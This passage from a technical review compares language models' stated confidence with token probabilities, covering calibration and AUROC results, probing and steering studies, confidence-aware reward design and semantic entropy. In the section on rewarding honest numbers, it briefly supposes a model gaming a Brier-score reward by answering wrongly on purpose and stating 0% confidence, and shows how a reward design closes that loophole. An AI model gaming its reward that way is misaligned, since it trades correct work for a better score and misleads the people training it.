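Activations at the line break influenced the confidence the model stated. The researchers took the difference between activations in high-confidence and low-confidence cases and added it at the line break, a technique called steering. This raised stated confidence, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it. The effect peaked in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon. Steering the token just after the line break had no effect. Copying the line break's activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one also lowered stated confidence, although the question and answer had not changed.

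The researchers then blocked the final colon from drawing directly on the question and answer. This changed the model's output in about 10% of cases, no more than a control did. With a shorter prompt, blocking the colon from drawing on the line break changed the output in 21% of cases. The model therefore seems to evaluate an answer as soon as it has processed it, and to retrieve the result when prompted for it. It probably uses other routes as well, because restoring the line break's activations after the researchers had scrambled the answer recovered only part of the original confidence.

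The same study provides evidence against the view that stated confidence is a simple readout of token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's log-probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Part of that gap may arise because activations are far more detailed than six summary numbers. This difference in detail does not affect a second finding, that changing the activations just before the answer, which produce its first token, had no effect on stated confidence.

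The additional information did not make stated confidence more accurate. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

If stated confidence only imitated human speech, it should not predict what the model does in another task. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether it predicts when a model will decline to answer. They gave 1,000 four-option factual questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each model had to choose an option. In a separate request, it was shown its choice and rated its confidence with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers later repeated the questions with a fifth option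 for declining to answer, which the models chose between 27% and 82% of the time.

In all four models, stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after controlling for the token probability of the original choice and the question's difficulty and content. For GPT-4o, adding stated confidence raised the pseudo-R², a measure of how well the analysis fit the model's decisions, from 0.153 to 0.215.

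Stated confidence was still a poor guide to correctness. Its AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities. Its calibration error was 0.16 to 0.27, but this was easy to correct with isotonic regression, which maps each stated level to the accuracy observed on a separate set of questions, without ever mapping a higher level to a lower accuracy. The error fell to between 0.005 and 0.032 according to the paper's text, but the paper's table gives 0.001 for GPT-4o. Like the temperature adjustment for P(True), this mapping did not improve discrimination.

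These results make pure imitation unlikely, but they do not show that stated confidence, or whatever produces it, causes a model to abstain. The study's causal experiment moved Gemma's abstention rate between 66.5% and 7.0%, using steering built from the model's token probabilities rather than its stated confidence. Stated confidence was only correlated with abstention, and both could come from a general caution about certain questions that the controls missed.

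### Correctness or consistency

A model could have an internal estimate of something other than correctness. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gave to the right option, and consistency as

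$$1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy over the $M$ options. Consistency is 1 if one option has all the probability and 0 if the options are equally likely. A model that gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of three others has an accuracy of 0.01 but a consistency of 0.88.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. The researchers then adjusted each model and added a probe, a formula that converts activations into a prediction. The correlation rose to 0.73 on test questions from categories left out of training.

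This looks like a learned sense of correctness, but the results differed by subject. On medical questions, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They were much too high for many questions on which the model reliably chose a wrong option, and they never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

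On science and medical questions, the predictions of the models trained on arithmetic followed consistency instead. In general, the less a question resembled the training data, the closer the prediction was to consistency. Yax and colleagues conclude that a model can learn how well it does on familiar kinds of question. On unfamiliar kinds, its best signal is how strongly it favors one answer, but it can favor a false answer as strongly as a true one.

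The trained predictions came from a probe, so the experiment does not settle what models express in words. It also computed consistency from the options' token probabilities, so it cannot distinguish an estimate of consistency from a readout of those probabilities. A probe in the middle layers still tracked consistency, which suggests that the signal was not simply copied from the output. The experiment is stronger evidence against a general sense of correctness, because even with correct answers to learn from, these models' predictions tracked accuracy only on questions similar to the training questions.

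The trivia experiment on Gemma also does not rule out the consistency explanation, because it compared stated confidence with the probability of one answer's tokens, not with how often the model would give an answer with the same meaning. Together, the studies best support a mixed explanation in which the model uses more than token probabilities to evaluate its answer, but this evaluation depends more on how strongly the model favors the answer than on whether the answer is right.

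### Where the inflation comes from

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, investigated why stated confidence and accuracy diverge. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would get a question right in 50 attempts and another to predict the confidence it would state. Each probe's prediction rises along one direction in the model's activation space. On new questions, the probes for Qwen2.5-7B reached an R² of 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence. But their directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity that stayed below 0.04.

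One pair of directions could miss a more complicated relationship, so they also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the sets was 76.0 to 79.6 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with about 79.1 degrees for random sets.

Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has accurate information about its chances of being right but doesn't use it when it states a number. This conclusion may be too strong, because they trained their accuracy probe on graded answers, so it may partly detect which types of problem the model usually gets right. The results of Yax and colleagues suggest that such a probe could fail on unfamiliar subjects.

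Steering confirmed that the confidence direction affects the stated number. On mathematics problems, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average confidence from 45% to 18% or raised it to 86%. Steering the confidence on each question toward the accuracy probe's prediction reduced Mistral 7B's calibration error on mathematics from 0.351 to 0.033.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They took wrong answers to which two 3-billion-parameter models had given high confidence and replaced each with the correct answer. In some cases stated confidence fell sharply, although an estimate of correctness should have risen. The researchers used these cases to trace which internal connections made high confidence numbers more likely than low ones. They found that 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, were responsible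 for 74% to 79% of this effect. Mostly the same components ranked highest on three different sets of questions, which suggests that they raise stated confidence in general, not just on particular subjects.

Steering ten of these components cut calibration error from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama-3.2-3B. But the steering applied the same kind of adjustment to every answer, so it may have corrected average confidence without making right and wrong answers easier to tell apart. Both repairs also require access to activations, so only the maker of a closed model could use them.

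### Reasoning before stating confidence

A model that reasons before stating its confidence has more evidence to use, such as a failed check or two methods that disagree. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved when its reasoning effort rose from low to standard. But models that reason still tend to state high confidence. Wang and colleagues, whose September 2026 study of confidence priors is described above, sampled answers from three open reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and even wrong answers mostly had high confidence.

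The process seems similar in a reasoning model. Kumaran and colleagues repeated their trivia experiments on Magistral Small, which writes a long trace before its answer, and again found information about confidence at the line break after the answer. This information was also spread through the trace, so erasing it at the line break had little effect.

Miao and Ungar report that reasoning can make a model's stated confidence worse, an effect they call "reasoning contamination". When a prompt asked only for a confidence, the directions for confidence and accuracy in the model's activations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When the prompt also asked for a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning that activations linked to higher confidence were linked to lower accuracy. But that prompt told the model to state its confidence before solving the problem, and the researchers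 measured activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The result therefore shows that asking for a solution changes how the model represents its confidence, but not that working through a problem first makes the stated number worse.

### Rewarding honest numbers

Developers can also train a model to state better numbers, using a scoring rule as the reward. A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. To see that the Brier score is proper, let $p$ be the probability that an answer is right, $c$ the stated confidence, and $z$ the outcome, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The expected penalty is

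$$\begin{aligned}
E[(c-z)^2] &= p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 \\
&= (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)
\end{aligned}$$

The model cannot change the last term by stating a different number, and the squared term is zero only when $c = p$.

Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. With the absolute difference $|c - z|$, a model that is right 70% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.42 if it states 70%, but only 0.30 if it states 100%, so training with this penalty would encourage overconfidence.

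The Brier penalty has a different loophole if it is the whole reward, because a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% and pay nothing. A method called RLCR closes it by also paying 1 for a right answer:

$$R = z - (c-z)^2$$

The expected reward is $p^2 - (c-p)^2$, where $p is the probability that the answer is correct and $c$ is the stated confidence. The reward is still highest at $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$, so the model gains from being right more often. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero.

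### Why the right reward may not be enough

In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the outputs it samples. Wang and colleagues use "confidence prior" to mean the distribution of confidence values that a model states before this training begins. If the prior is concentrated on a few high values, the model rarely samples a low one and so rarely learns that it would receive a higher reward.

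Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time but almost always states 95% confidence. Its expected Brier penalty is 0.63, and stating 30% would reduce this to 0.21. But if it states 30% only once in a thousand samples, a training step that draws 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of including one that states 30%. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that the expected push toward or away from a confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

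Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own outcome. For a question with a 30% success rate, the target is 65% for a right answer and 15% for a wrong one. Right answers therefore get higher targets than wrong ones, but the average target, 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.30, still matches the success rate. The training set includes equal numbers of answers for each target value, so the model practices using the whole scale. The model learns only the confidence from wrong answers, not the reasoning.

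Wang and colleagues tested CalibSFT with RLCR and four other reward designs. CoCA, DCPO and C3RL also train answers and confidence together, while ReDoubt trains confidence after training for correct answers has finished. The table gives averages over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others. Each pair of values shows the result without and then with CalibSFT.

| Reward design | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, other | ECE, other |
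|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.31 → 0.18 |
| ReDoubt | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.70 → 0.74 | 0.24 → 0.19 |
| CoCA | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.24 → 0.19 |
| DCPO | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.68 → 0.73 | 0.32 → 0.17 |
| C3RL | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.62 → 0.63 | 0.48 → 0.17 |

The untrained model had an AUROC of 0.72 on mathematics and 0.66 elsewhere. RLCR alone therefore improved discrimination on the test benchmarks, although AUROC did not rise during training. A concentrated prior seems to slow learning but not prevent it.

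All the training questions were mathematical. CalibSFT reduced calibration error more on the other benchmarks than on mathematics, but it raised AUROC less there. Without reinforcement learning, it lowered AUROC on the other benchmarks from 0.66 to 0.61. This fits Yax and colleagues' finding that what a model learns about its accuracy applies mainly to questions like those in its training.

### Teaching a small model its own consistency

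Fine-tuning can also create a concentrated prior if the training examples lack low confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state, in a single answer, a confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers were correct. The target ranged from 5% if none were correct to 95% if all were. Cacioli pre-registered the study, publishing the plan and the criteria for success in advance. Cacioli calls the method self-consistency, but the targets required an answer key, so a model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would get a target of 5% despite being perfectly consistent.

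The training set included only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training on wrong answers. The attempt failed, with AUROC on new trivia questions falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed nearly all the low confidence targets, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95%.

In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, higher than the 0.701 from the entropy of the original model's first answer token. A control model trained on randomly shuffled targets scored 0.501, so the gain did not come from learning the format.

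The new model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It stated 5% for 494 of the 1,000 test questions, of which it got 22.3% right, and 95% for 498, of which it got 77.1% right. Most of its training targets had been at those extremes, because Gemma usually got a question right in all ten samples or in none. The training also lowered trivia accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

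## Verbalized confidence compared with token probabilities

Users of closed models usually can't retrain them as Cacioli did, so they need to know which score works better in the model as it is. Tian and colleagues had no token probabilities for the closed models in their 2023 study, so they couldn't compare them with stated confidence in those models. People still often cite the study as showing that stated confidence works better than token probabilities.

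### What the 2023 study compared

Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. They compared the confidence a model stated alongside its answer to what they called the model's conditional probability. The table gives calibration error and selective accuracy (the area under the rejection accuracy curve). Each pair shows the result for stated confidence first and conditional probability second.

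| Model and questions | Calibration error | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.024 / 0.078 | 0.937 / 0.950 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.201 / 0.219 | 0.843 / 0.820 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.350 / 0.445 | 0.622 / 0.462 |
| Claude 1, TriviaQA | 0.049 / 0.074 | 0.839 / 0.915 |
| Claude 1, SciQ | 0.265 / 0.216 | 0.663 / 0.786 |
| Claude 1, TruthfulQA | 0.440 / 0.432 | 0.411 / 0.418 |

GPT-4's stated confidence had the lower calibration error on all three sets. On TriviaQA, it kept this advantage after both scores were rescaled on marked answers, with an error of 0.038 against 0.067. Its selective accuracy there was slightly worse, but asking for four guesses instead of one raised it to 0.959. Claude 1's stated confidence had worse selective accuracy on all three sets and worse calibration on two of them.

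The researchers estimated the conditional probability by asking each question ten times, having a GPT model judge which answers meant the same, and taking the share of the most common answer. The study therefore compares stated confidence with agreement in meaning. A caption in the paper calls this baseline "log probabilities", which may have helped the misreading spread.

The baseline also estimated confidence as a share of only ten answers, so its scores moved in steps of 0.1 and had a standard error of 0.13 when the true share was 0.8. However, doubling the number of samples for GPT-3.5 did not meaningfully improve calibration. Claude's samples used its default top-p of 0.7. If one answer's first token had a probability of 0.7, Claude would have begun with it every time, so the samples could agree more than the model's probabilities warranted. The most common of ten answers may also be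 right more often than a single answer, which would raise selective accuracy even if the confidence score were no better. This may explain part of Claude 1's deficit.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used open models to make the comparison that the 2023 study could not. They gave the same one-turn prompt to five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the same three sources of questions plus MMLU. The token-probability score was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities in the reply where the model gave that answer. On average, this score had a lower calibration error than stated confidence (0.308 against 0.433) and a higher AUROC (0.757 against 0.702).

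### Results with real token probabilities

Xiong and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities on GPT-3, whose interface returned log-probabilities. They report an AUROC of 0.522 for stated confidence and 0.605 for token probabilities, and call the gap narrow. These two figures seem to average over different prompts. When GPT-3 gave several guesses, stated confidence averaged 0.542 across the paper's five sets of questions and length-normalized probability averaged 0.605. When it reasoned step by step, the averages were 0.503 and 0.556. Token probabilities lead by 0.05 to 0.06 with either prompt, but neither score separated correct from incorrect answers well.

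The gap was far wider on medical questions. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, gave nine models 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing exam. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, replied with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, without explaining their choice. The researchers compared this stated confidence with the token probability of the letter.

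| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Based on the published error rates for GPT-4o, a doctor using the best cut-off for the letter's probability would check about 28% of the answers and find 87% of the mistakes. With the best cut-off for stated confidence, the doctor would check 38% and find 74%. The researchers chose and tested both cut-offs on the same questions, so results on new questions would probably be somewhat worse. The letter's probability also did better than stated confidence on exams from mainland China, Taiwan, France and India, although its AUROC for Phi-3-Mini fell to 0.56 on the mainland Chinese exam.

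Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, reached a different conclusion after testing 80 models, the newest from early 2025. They used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. In a single prompt, they asked each model for a short explanation, an answer letter, a confidence from 0 to 100, and hedging words wherever it was unsure. They took three scores from each reply: the stated confidence, the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole reply, and a rating of the hedging by another model, Llama 4 Maverick. For GPT-4.1, the conclusion depends on the measure used.

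| Score for GPT-4.1 | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.176 | 0.748 |
| Token probabilities, whole reply | 0.074 | 0.684 |
| Hedging, rated by another model | 0.166 | 0.748 |

The study has both verbalized confidence scores and token-probability scores for 13 GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The token-probability scores had lower calibration error for 10 of these models, while the verbalized scores had higher AUROC for 11. The study has no token-probability scores for Claude or for OpenAI's reasoning models.

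Averaged over all 80 models, the hedging rating did best on both measures, and Tao and colleagues recommend it. But its results for small models call for caution. Qwen3-0.6B got only 25% of the questions right, and its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.526), yet the hedging rating reached 0.763. The researchers found that the rater gave low confidence to replies that ignored the instructions, and many of those were wrong. The rater may also have noticed mistakes, since it saw the question and the explanation and gets 79% of MMLU-Pro right. A user who adds a second model as a rater may therefore get that model's judgment of the answer as well as a measure of the first model's doubts.

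### Whether the two scores agree with each other

The studies above test each score against correct answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, instead tested whether the scores rise and fall together. They gave 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families eight classification tasks of at most 200 questions each. Each model stated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers computed the probability of its chosen option relative to the other options.

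The correlation between verbalized confidence and token probability averaged 0.135 across questions. A linear relationship that weak would explain only about 2% of the variation in either score. The correlation rose to 0.48 when each point was a model's average for one task and prompt. Models with high token probabilities therefore tend to state high confidence overall, but this is little help in deciding which of a model's answers to check.

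Verbalized confidence was compared with semantic entropy, estimated from five samples, on open-ended questions from TriviaQA and CoQA. The two measures agreed more closely on TriviaQA than on CoQA, and usually more closely in instruction-tuned models than in base models.

A weak correlation between the two scores does not show which one better predicts correctness, or that either is useless. In a small test on the eight classification tasks, the researchers took 16 replies per question from GPT-4.1 nano and chose the answer by vote. Weighting each vote by its stated confidence gave 78.3% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for a plain vote. The plain vote used a prompt that did not ask for confidence, so the weights may not account for the whole gain.

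Opening the prompt with criticism, praise or an irrelevant remark also raised the model's stated confidence and weakened its correlation with the token probabilities. Instructing the model to reflect its internal probabilities did not significantly strengthen the correlation.

### Good calibration by coincidence

GPT-4.1's low calibration error in the 80-model study is partly luck. Its confidence score is a geometric mean of token probabilities, and most of those tokens belong to the explanation rather than the answer. A calibration error of 0.074 requires the average score to be within 0.074 of the model's accuracy, which was 0.791. The average was that close on MMLU-Pro, but nothing makes it match accuracy on easier or harder questions.

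On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the raw probability of GPT-3's output looked well calibrated only when the model was nearly always wrong. With the prompt for several guesses, GPT-3 got 11.5% of the problems right, and the calibration error was 0.077 for raw probability and 0.774 for stated confidence. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose to 52.3% and the error of the raw probability rose to 0.523. This error equals the accuracy because the probability of a long output is practically zero.

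AUROC is therefore the better basis for choosing a score when the user has marked answers and can recalibrate. Without marked answers, the user has to take the stated or computed confidence as it is, so calibration matters more.

### Which tokens the score covers

The medical study and the 80-model study both used multiple-choice questions, so the question format alone does not explain why they disagree. They also measured token probability differently. The medical study used the probability of the answer letter, while the 80-model study averaged over the entire reply. Bentegeac and colleagues also tested perplexity, which covers the entire reply, and it did worse than the letter's probability for every model. For Llama 3.1 70B, the AUROC was 0.77 for perplexity and 0.84 for the letter's probability, even though the rest of the reply was only a fixed sentence and a confidence number. A full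 explanation contains many more tokens that have little to do with whether the letter is right.

Using only the probability of the answer letter after an explanation may not solve the problem, because the explanation nearly determines the letter, just as hidden reasoning does. Xiong and colleagues tested a score that used only the tokens of the final result. Its AUROC averaged 0.625 when GPT-3 gave several guesses, but 0.554 when it reasoned first. Accuracy also differed between the two prompts, so the reasoning may not be the only cause of the lower AUROC.

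### The prompt before the answer

The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the text before it, and researchers don't always compute that probability using the prompt that produced the answer. Kim and Kang isolated this effect by keeping each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changing only the prompt used to compute the token probabilities. The table shows averages over 20 combinations of model and question set.

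| Score for the same answers | Average score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probabilities after the original prompt | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | – | 0.433 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence has a higher AUROC than token probabilities after the bare question and a lower one after the original prompt. The score with the higher AUROC changed between the two contexts in 13 of the 20 combinations, and in 8 of those the difference was statistically significant in both contexts. Token probabilities have almost the same calibration error in both contexts, although their average was below accuracy in 18 combinations after the bare question and above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt.

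Most of the change in AUROC appeared when the researchers added an instruction that asked for only a short guess and did not mention confidence, so the request for a confidence had little to do with the change. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that removing the request for confidence left accuracy unchanged and had limited effects on the token probabilities.

A likely explanation is lexical uncertainty. When asked for the capital of France with no other instructions, a chat model might usually begin with "The capital of France is", leaving "Paris" a probability of only 0.05 as the first word. When told to give just the answer, it might give "Paris" a probability of 0.95, although its confidence in the city is the same. If the model's tendency to start with a full sentence varies between questions, the low probabilities will also rank the answers badly.

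This explanation fits the results for multiple-choice questions, where the prompt asks for a letter and leaves little choice of wording. There, changing the prompt shifted the AUROC difference by only 0.043 on average and never changed which score was better.

The comparison also depends on how free-form answers are graded. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer, instead of accepting answers that contain it or are contained in it, lowered measured accuracy by 0.106. With the bare question as the prompt, the stricter rule shifted the difference in calibration error by 0.181 in favor of token probabilities, because token probabilities were already too low and stated confidence was too high. With the original prompt, both were too high, and the difference shifted by only 0.005.

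Users of closed models usually avoid the problem of context because the interface returns probabilities for the tokens the model has just generated, computed with the original prompt as context. The problem arises if a user pastes an answer into a new prompt to have it scored, or sets a cut-off with one prompt and applies it with another.

Stated confidence is also sensitive to wording. Kim and Kang gave the models answers to rate. On TriviaQA, the models rated a correct answer 0.114 higher in its standard form than under a listed alternative name, about twice the average difference of 0.056 between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Their stated confidence therefore varied more with the name used than with whether the answer was correct, although in principle it applies to the claim and not its wording.

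### Base and post-trained models

Post-training tends to worsen the calibration of token probabilities, so a comparison with verbalized confidence can favor token probabilities more on base models than on chat models. The 80-model study includes both base and chat versions of six Qwen3 models of different sizes. The following figures are averages of its results for these models.

| Six Qwen3 models | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, token | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
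|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Post-trained | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Token probabilities were clearly better calibrated than verbalized confidence before post-training and slightly worse calibrated after it. Tao and colleagues write that post-training improved all three kinds of score on both calibration error and AUROC, but in their table the calibration error of the token-probability score rose in all six models. Its AUROC rose in five of them, so post-training made the probabilities less well calibrated but mostly better at ranking answers.

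Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for stated confidence, with a calibration error of 0.287 in instruction-tuned models and 0.191 in base models. Their prompts may explain part of this difference. The base models saw two solved examples with confidences of 4 to 6 out of 10, which could have lowered their stated confidence from the usual high values. The instruction-tuned models did not see the same examples.

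### Ties among stated values

Another weakness of stated confidence is that models use so few values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* that Qwen3-32B stated only eight different values on SST-2, a set of film review excerpts to label as positive or negative. It stated exactly 95% for more than half of its answers.

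Ties limit how well a score can discriminate. Because they count as half, if a share $t$ of the pairs of right and wrong answers are tied, AUROC cannot exceed

$$1 - \frac{t}{2}$$

If a model states 95% confidence for half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, a quarter of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer are tied. AUROC then can't be higher than 0.875, even if the model ranks every other pair correctly. Token probabilities rarely tie, because they can take almost any value between 0 and 1.

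Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of stated confidence was 1.23 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and 0.71 for its Qwen3 counterpart. The average correlation between stated confidence and token probabilities also fell between the two generations, from 0.340 to 0.218. A wider spread did not make stated confidence more accurate, and models with a wider spread tended to have larger differences between stated confidence and token probabilities.

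Ties can also distort the measurement of selective accuracy. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right. It states 95% confidence for 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 90% for the other 40. A user can keep all 100 answers with an accuracy of 80%, or the top 60 with an accuracy of 90%, but can't use stated confidence to select the top 80 because the lower 40 are tied. A curve that joins the two points with a straight line still shows an accuracy of 85% for 80 answers, while a stepwise curve stays at 80% until the user discards the whole lower group. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that this choice greatly changed the ranking of methods. Agreement among repeated answers, which also takes few values when there are few samples, fell from best with straight lines to worst with steps.

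Their remedy is to average over the numbers the model could have stated, weighting each by its probability:

$$\bar{c} = \sum_v p(v)\, v$$

Here $v$ is a possible confidence value and $p(v)$ is the probability the model assigns to it. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in two answers. For the first, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to 95 and 0.1 to 90, so the weighted confidence is 94.5%. For the second, it assigns 0.6 to 95, 0.3 to 90 and 0.1 to 70, so the weighted confidence is 91%. The weighted values show that the second answer is more doubtful, even though the stated confidence is the same.

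Lin and colleagues used a similar average for GPT-3 in 2022. In the 2026 study, which covered two models and four question sets, weighting raised the area under the stepwise curve by 2.3 points over plain stated confidence, the best result of any method tested. Weighting requires no extra requests, but the interface must return the probabilities of the digits.

Weighting helps only if the model spreads some probability over lower values, and *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) suggests that this does not always happen. When a model in that study rated its certainty from 1 to 5, it wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of scenarios designed to leave it uncertain, compared with 14% when it used words. Most of the probability was on the "5", so a weighted average would stay close to 5.

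If the interface doesn't return token probabilities, a user can approximate the weighted value by asking for the confidence several times and averaging. Each request should contain the same proposed answer, or the average will mix confidence in different answers. Averaging removes some ties, but the repeated requests mean that stated confidence is no longer cheap.

### Which score to use

If the answer is a single letter or label and the interface returns its probability, that probability is a better choice than stated confidence. It ranked answers better for all nine models in the medical study, including three closed ones. The models answered without explanation, so the results suit the few current OpenAI models that return log-probabilities with reasoning off. The cut-off has to be set on questions with known answers, because GPT-4o's best cut-off was so close to 1 that it rounds to 100%.

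For short free answers, the results on open models also favor token probabilities, if the score covers only the answer's tokens and comes from the reply in which the model produced them. When a reply includes an explanation, a score over all its tokens detects mistakes poorly, and the model's stated confidence ranked answers better in most of the GPT, Gemini and Grok models of early 2025. If the interface returns probabilities for the digits of the stated confidence, weighting the digits by those probabilities is worth trying there too.

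Stated confidence and repeated sampling are the only options for models whose token probabilities are always hidden, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The results from Tian and colleagues are therefore more relevant to these models than to the dispute about logits, although their findings for GPT-4 and Claude 1 conflict and date from 2023. More recent evidence on an open model favors sampling. Tao and colleagues measured how often ten further replies from Qwen3-32B agreed with its original answer, and this gave an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.689 for stated confidence and 0.688 for token probabilities. A program can compare those replies directly because they ended in letters, but comparing free answers requires a method for deciding which of them have the same meaning.

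## Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy in 2023. A program samples several answers to a question, clusters those that mean the same thing in reply to that question, and computes the entropy over the clusters. One version needs only the text of the answers, so it works with any closed model.

### The algorithm

The method has four steps:

1. Send the question to the model $M$ times, each time in a new conversation. Most studies use ten answers.
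2. Sort the answers into clusters. The first answer starts the first cluster. Compare each later answer with the first member of each existing cluster, and add it to a cluster if the two answers entail each other as replies to the question. If it matches no cluster, it starts a new one.
3. Estimate the probability $p(c)$ that the model gives an answer in cluster $c$.
4. Compute the entropy, $-\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c)$.

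The rule in the second step is greedy, because the program never reconsiders an answer after placing it in a cluster. Comparing each answer with only one member of a cluster saves work and gives the right result as long as sameness is transitive.

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of asking a model for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The correct answer is KRAS G12C, a mutant form of a protein, but the model sometimes named a different mutant, G12D. Suppose ten sampled answers are, in order, G12C, G12C, G12D, G12C, G12C, G12D, G12C, EGFR, G12D and G12C. The third answer doesn't match the first, so it starts a second cluster. The eighth matches neither cluster, so it starts a third. The program makes 12 comparisons and ends with clusters of 6, 3 and 1. Each comparison tests entailment in both directions, which makes 24 entailment checks in total.

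Dividing the cluster sizes by ten gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The entropy is

$$-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.3\ln 0.3 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.307 + 0.361 + 0.230 = 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

Ten answers with the same meaning would give a score of 0, and ten different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30. The lowest score above zero is 0.33, when nine answers share a meaning and one differs. Ten answers can produce at most 42 different scores, so many questions will tie.

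The score applies to the question rather than to any one answer. Farquhar and colleagues drew one more answer at a temperature of 0.1, treated it as the model's best guess, and tested whether the entropy predicted that this guess was wrong.

They drew the other answers at temperature 1 and found that sampling details made little difference. Kuhn and colleagues, who worked with older base models, got the best results at 0.5. Higher temperatures made the answers more varied but less accurate. At 1.5, many answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, and the program correctly judged whether answers meant the same thing in only 61 of the 100 cases they checked.

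### The entailment judge

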